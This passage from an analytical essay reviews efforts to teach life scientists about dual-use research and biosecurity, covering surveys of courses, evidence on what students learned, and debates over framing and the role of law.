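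Husbands, in *Framing Biosecurity as Part of Responsible Science*, gives several reasons for this approach, which the Warsaw participants had also preferred. Life scientists already regulate much of their own conduct through guidelines and custom, and interest in research integrity was growing around the world. Security training suits specialists whose work it directly affects, but teaching framed around responsibility can reach people throughout universities, industry and public health.

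Husbands also wants scientists to be "part of the solution, not part of the problem". A lesson that opens with prohibitions can make listeners feel like suspects, an effect Dando and Rappert had also tried to avoid.

*Engaging Scientists to Address Implications of Advances in S&T* (Husbands 2022) uses IAP as one of its main examples. It describes scientific workshops that IAP, national academies and international unions of life scientists held for three successive BWC review conferences. The European Union also supported five regional workshops in 2017 and 2018, in Ukraine, Mexico, Jordan, South Africa and the Philippines. At the request of the treaty's staff, IAP and the US academy sent additional scientists and commissioned papers on regional trends in science for three of the workshops. Scientists evidently will work with the treaty when asked for their expertise, but they might have taken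 part just as readily if the invitation had stressed security.

Husbands also points to signs that the idea has caught on. In 2013 the BWC's member states agreed on "the value of using science responsibly" as a common theme for outreach to different scientific disciplines. The Global Partnership, which later paid for Bradford's textbook, made responsible science the theme of a meeting that October. The head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons spoke of "a culture of responsible science" in the 2013 Nobel Peace Prize lecture. All three examples come from diplomats and security officials, who already saw misuse as a problem, so they provide little evidence about whether biologists find the idea more convincing.

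Evidence from Switzerland is more relevant. Oeschger and Jenal (2018), in *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, report on discussions that the Swiss Academy of Sciences held with more than 40 representatives of most of the country's academic life science institutions. The representatives considered a formal code of conduct too restrictive, but welcomed education and the chance to demonstrate scientists' responsibility to society. The academy produced a brochure instead of a code. However, the representatives were choosing between a code and education, not between ethics and security, and institutions have an obvious interest in the less restrictive option.

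A proper test would be to teach similar classes the same material, presenting it as ethics to some and as security to others, and then compare what the students knew and did. Husbands cites no such test, and works for the academy that ran the institutes. The Warsaw participants found that cases interested students more than legal structures did, which is consistent with Husbands's view. On this evidence, an appeal to responsibility probably makes scientists more willing to listen, but nobody has shown that they learn more.

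### How much law does a researcher need?

A reader could finish the guide's misuse chapter knowing very little about the law. The committee introduces the BWC in one sentence, together with the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons, and gives its full name in a footnote. It then says that the biological and chemical treaties ban the development of weapons but "do not directly restrict research". The BWC binds states, which pass national laws that bind individuals, but the chapter does not explain any of these laws, so a hurried reader might conclude that the law does not concern researchers.

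Many readers will not know this. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* cites research from Argentina, Kenya and Ukraine that found low awareness there, as in Britain. Legal duties have also become more prominent in some places since the guide appeared. UNU-CRIS, a research institute of the United Nations University, says the European Union's motto for science changed from "open to the world" in 2015 to "as open as possible and as closed as necessary" in 2020. Universities there have to comply with export controls and measures to protect sensitive knowledge.

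Husbands replies that the two approaches are compatible. Many laws reflect social norms, and the BWC reflects a norm against using disease as a weapon, so a class on responsible conduct can lead naturally to the treaty. Everyone would learn the general responsibilities, and people in the riskier fields would then study security and law in more detail. In *Protecting Human Subjects While Doing Global Science*, Nath and Winnacker add that they expect users to adapt the guidance to their own country's laws, which an international guide could hardly list.

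More law would not settle the hardest cases. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) points out that because the BWC is linked to research only indirectly, it is unclear which work is acceptable, even in defensive programmes. Even a student who knew the treaty thoroughly would need judgement to decide about the bird flu experiments.

Husbands's reply is convincing as long as the people who need the detailed training get it. The guide directs readers to Bradford's lectures, but a busy teacher may stop after the nine pages. Although national laws differ, the BWC's text is the same everywhere, so the committee could have explained it in a page and told readers to find out who enforces it in their own country.

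## How widely was dual use taught, and did the teaching work?

### The surveys of 2008 and 2009

The main surveys of dual-use teaching date from just before the Warsaw workshop. Mancini and Revill (2008), in *Fostering the Biosecurity Norm*, examined 142 life science degree courses at 57 universities in 29 European countries. They chose up to four leading universities per country and, where possible, two undergraduate and two master's courses at each. They searched the course pages for material on biosecurity, dual use, bioethics, biosafety, arms control and codes of conduct, using translation software where necessary, then wrote to course coordinators and professors to check the results. Revill also surveyed courses in the United Kingdom, and other researchers ran similar surveys in Japan and Israel. The National Research Council summarises all these surveys.

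| Place | Courses (universities) | Bioethics | Biosecurity | Dual use | Biological weapons or the BWC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 142 (57) | 68 | 7 | 29 | 22 |
| Japan | 197 (62) | 138 | 3 | 94 | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 57 (31) | 27 | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| Israel | 35 (6) | 28 | 0 | not given | not given |

The bioethics and biosecurity columns count dedicated modules, except in the British survey, which counted any material on the subject. None of the British courses covered the BWC. The Japanese figure for dual use includes courses that discussed the misuse of science, whatever they called it. The Israeli researchers looked only at biosafety and bioethics courses, where they were most likely to find relevant teaching. For Europe, the National Research Council gives 21 courses in the last column instead of 22.

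The seven European courses with a biosecurity module belonged to three universities, and every module was optional. The one at Jagiellonian University in Poland lasted 30 hours, but students could choose from more than 150 others. Those at Uppsala in Sweden usually took two to four hours. At the University of Vienna, one man had built a module around his experience as a weapons inspector in Iraq, and it would probably not have existed without him.

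A web search misses some teaching. Universities restricted some course pages to staff and published only summaries of other courses, and a lecturer may discuss the mousepox experiment without listing it. The letters filled few of these gaps, since only 47 of about 300 people replied. The term "dual use" was also a problem, because in Japan 17 of the 24 people who answered did not know it as applied to biology.

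Of the 142 European courses, 29 mentioned dual use, 33 apparently did not, and 80 were unclear or inaccessible, so the true share that mentioned it could be anywhere from a fifth to about three-quarters. The shortage of biosecurity modules is a more certain finding, because a course page is much more likely to list a whole module than part of a lecture. Many of the mentions the survey found were slight, and one teacher described the coverage as "very basic".

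The replies also help to explain the gap. Several teachers said they had no time to spare. One feared that the subject would frighten students, and another wrote that it was not their "cup of tea". A respondent at a leading university saw no need for it because the department did no research with a biosecurity risk. But one teacher decided after reading the questions to add the subject to an introductory course that year.

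In the United States, the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) asked university deans about their programmes, did some searching of its own, and found 14 universities that taught graduate or professional students in biomedicine about dual-use research.

The AAAS and the National Research Council also sent a survey of attitudes to 10,000 AAAS members in the life sciences. Only about 20 per cent replied, so the results may describe people who already cared about the subject. Of those who replied, 68 per cent wanted more lectures and materials on dual use for students, but only 55 per cent thought institutions should make training compulsory. The head of each laboratory should take the main responsibility for training its staff, according to 86 per cent. This would be difficult in practice, because many heads of laboratories had never learnt about dual use themselves.

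### Later assessments

*Education and Security*, Mancini's 2016 doctoral thesis at Bradford, brings together later surveys from several countries, including Morocco and Pakistan. References to biosecurity or dual use appeared in anywhere from under a tenth to a quarter of cases, and were generally only mentions.

More recent assessments by international bodies agree but give no numbers. According to WHO's *Towards a global guidance framework for the responsible use of life sciences* (2022), curricula and on-the-job training typically overlook or underemphasise the risks of accident and misuse. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, says much the same in almost the same words, so its statement is probably not an independent finding.

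The newest count covers a different field, farming and food. Ibbotson and Shang (2026), in *The urgent need for biosecurity education within the agribusiness sector*, reviewed 199 courses at 60 European universities, using course pages available up to September 2024. Seven courses, all at master's level, had clear biosecurity content. None visibly covered biological weapons or deliberate attacks on crops and livestock. "Biosecurity" in these courses mostly meant keeping pests and diseases out of farms and food.

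Their figures are slightly inconsistent. The text and a table give 54 courses with "some" biosecurity content, while a chart caption gives 59. Adding the other categories brings the totals to 193 and 198, neither of which reaches 199. This does not affect the main result, but agribusiness courses differ too much from the biology degrees of 2008 for the two surveys to show a trend.

Ibbotson and Shang had some of the same difficulties as the earlier researchers. They could not access the content of 29 courses, and they note that Portuguese has one word, *biossegurança*, for both biosafety and biosecurity. They also expect that most veterinary degrees teach disease control without calling it biosecurity.

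### Who used the materials?

The materials available to teachers are much easier to identify than the ones they used. Bradford does not appear to have published a count of the courses that use the EMR, and IAP does not appear to have published one for *Doing Global Science*. Download figures would help only a little, because a lecturer may download 21 lectures without teaching any of them.

In November 2008 Mancini and Revill were still drafting the lectures for Bradford and its Italian partner, and they intended to test them at universities in 2009. *Toward a collaborative, collective and integrative international CBRN security education*, a review by Magne, Ibbotson and colleagues of teaching on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear security, dates the EMR to 2006, which is hard to accept if the material was still being drafted in late 2008.

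Mancini reports that 69 per cent of 376 educators in one international project said they planned to change a course to include biosecurity or dual use, as did 46 per cent of 227 in Morocco. Nobody reports how many went on to do it. There are a few signs of lasting change, though none is IAP's work. One professor told Mancini that a new master's degree in biosafety and biosecurity had drawn almost two hundred applications. In another country, a national accreditation council was adding biosafety, biosecurity and bioethics to the aims of relevant degrees as each came up for review. A Kenyan university launched a bachelor's degree in biosafety and biosecurity in May 2024, which Magne and colleagues credit to the university and the International Federation of Biosafety Associations.

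Magne and colleagues want someone to map existing projects, which suggests that even specialists have no full list. They say that teaching material comes mainly from committed individuals, civil society and international organisations, and that a lack of steady funding prevents long-term work. WHO says that some past efforts succeeded and lasted, but that it is not always clear whether others did.

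### What students learned

Mancini's thesis has the most detailed results. It assesses separately whether students liked the teaching, learnt anything and behaved differently afterwards, and whether the risk fell. It was not an outside evaluation, since Mancini had worked on several of the projects and Malcolm Dando was one of the thesis's examiners, but it reports bad results as well as good ones.

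Students liked the teaching. In a series of European seminars, 164 of 180 said they would recommend a similar seminar to other students. Teachers whom Mancini interviewed attributed this to discussion, case studies, and examples close to the students' own work. One teacher said students were not necessarily interested at first, because they did not understand what the subject was about.

The evidence that the seminars improved knowledge is weaker. After the same seminars, 88 per cent of those asked chose the right meaning of "dual use" from a list, but only 46 per cent knew that the 1925 Geneva Protocol was the first treaty listed to ban the use of toxic and biological weapons. Nobody had tested them beforehand, and 70 per cent said they had already known that biology could be used for hostile purposes, so some would presumably have chosen the right meaning of "dual use" without the seminar.

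A larger project did test students before and after teaching, and the scores fell. Of 453 students, 63 per cent picked the correct description of laboratory biosafety beforehand and 49 per cent afterwards. On a question about laboratory biosecurity, the share who answered correctly fell from 47 to 44 per cent. Mancini suspects that many students had known only the word "biosafety" and confused the two terms after meeting "biosecurity" for the first time. This is plausible, since more of them chose descriptions of theft and misuse after the teaching. The seminars also differed in language and format, and their main aim was to raise awareness. Even so, they did a poor job of teaching students to distinguish accidents from theft.

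Students found it harder to apply the idea of dual use than to define it. Only about a quarter of those at the European seminars thought that the research they were studying might raise a dual-use issue. Some of the others may have been right, since the question gave no way to check their answers. In a master's programme in neuroscience, 20 of the 25 students chose to write about their country's position on the weapons treaties rather than about a case of possible misuse and how to prevent it. One professor told Mancini that students could retell the example from class but could not go beyond it, and blamed the lack of other cases for them to practise on.

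### Team-Based Learning against lectures

In the textbook by Whitby and colleagues, Novossiolova argues that Team-Based Learning works better than lectures. Her evidence is how participants at six European seminars in 2012 answered one question, which asked them to choose the best definition of the dual-use dilemma. She first compares 45 people at Bradford and Delft, who had active teaching, with 165 who heard lectures in Milan, Turin, Coimbra and Granada. She then compares the 30 at Bradford, the only ones who had Team-Based Learning, with everyone else. She reports an advantage for the active methods in both comparisons.

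The comparison was not fair. The same question was on the quiz at Bradford, so people there had already read about the subject and discussed the answer in their teams. The 30 people at Bradford also included the tutors and two experts. Students were not randomly assigned to a teaching method, and the universities differed in much besides their teaching. Novossiolova also misstates the size of the second comparison group as 210, which is the total for all six seminars. Without Bradford, the group should have had 180 people.

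A single question about a definition would be a poor test of a teaching method. If most people can answer it after a lecture, as Mancini's 88 per cent suggests, a better method can raise the score only a little. Team-Based Learning is supposed to help people reason about hard cases, so a fair trial would give both groups a new case and compare their reasoning.

When Bradford respondents were asked what they had gained, 41 per cent mentioned the teaching method and 34 per cent a better understanding of dual use and misuse. When they were asked what was important to remember about dual use, 41 per cent named the possible risks and effects on society, and 21 per cent the need to consider risks early. They evidently enjoyed the session and took in its main message, but they completed the questionnaire straight afterwards, so it did not measure how long they remembered it.

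Novossiolova also cites research from other subjects in which active learning helped students apply what they knew to new situations. This research supports the method better than her own figures do, and it makes it reasonable for teachers to prefer discussion to lectures until someone runs a proper trial in dual-use teaching.

### From knowledge to conduct

There is very little evidence that teaching changed what scientists do. Mancini relies on interviews with professors who had introduced the courses, and calls results on conduct and risk "still scarce". One professor said that doctoral students who had taken the course handled solvents more carefully than others. Another had heard colleagues complain that students now asked awkward questions about how the laboratory disposed of waste. A third said that students who used to see no ethical problems in research projects now made good suggestions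 about them.

These accounts are encouraging, but the professors were judging their own teaching, and most of their examples concern laboratory safety. Students who learn to handle waste properly may still not recognise a dangerous experiment.

In the American attitude survey, 15 per cent of respondents (260 people) said that concern about dual use had led them to change something, such as the design of their research, what they communicated or whom they worked with. A similar share, 16 per cent, thought their own research had dual-use potential. The survey did not establish whether the changes were sensible (dropping a harmless foreign collaborator would have counted) or whether any course had prompted them.

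Teaching's effect on the risk of an attack is probably impossible to measure directly, because attacks are so rare that nobody could tell whether it had prevented one. Mancini proposes more practical signs of success, such as fewer infections, thefts and losses in laboratories, and suggests using alumni networks to survey graduates once they are at work. This would take years and steady funding, which few of the projects had.

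### Is ignorance the main problem?

Most of these programmes assume that scientists would act more responsibly if they knew more. In *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge*, Marris, Jefferson and Lentzos argue that this assumption puts too much of the burden on individual scientists and casts them as "naive dupes" who let dangerous knowledge slip to outsiders. They say it leaves out the institutions, including military ones, that pay for research and decide what it is for. It also treats some research as dangerous in itself, when the danger depends on who uses it, with what skills and in what organisation. They cite interviews in which British scientists were far more willing to help with biosecurity if people saw them as guardians.

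The bird flu dispute supports part of this criticism. In a note to her chapter, Novossiolova says that she invented the Dutch researchers' ignorance in the Bradford exercise to provoke discussion. The lead researcher, Ron Fouchier, had long taken part in Dutch debates on dual use and had belonged to the focus group for the Dutch academy's code of conduct. The scientist at the centre of the field's best-known controversy therefore already knew what a course would have taught him. People disagreed about whether the benefits justified the risk, which a lesson on the meaning of dual use would not have settled.

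Some problems would also remain even if every student took a course. In Mancini's interviews, one professor said that a student may know the right procedure but be in too weak a position to object when a senior colleague in the laboratory says there is no need for it. WHO also mentions a lack of leadership, role models and professional incentives.

Defenders of education can reply that they never offered it as a complete remedy. Mancini and Revill wrote in 2008 that it was "not a silver bullet", and Marris and her co-authors themselves call it worthwhile as part of a larger strategy. The surveys also found teachers who had never heard of dual use, and people cannot weigh a risk that has never occurred to them. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that the value of a course depends partly on what happens outside the classroom.

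One professor therefore wanted to train existing laboratory staff alongside students, so that graduates would not hear at work that everyone had managed for twenty years without such precautions. Another said that scientists who notice a problem need an office they can turn to for advice. WHO similarly recommends that universities teach the subject, that governments introduce and enforce rules, and that research institutions and funders promote safety and security at every stage of research.
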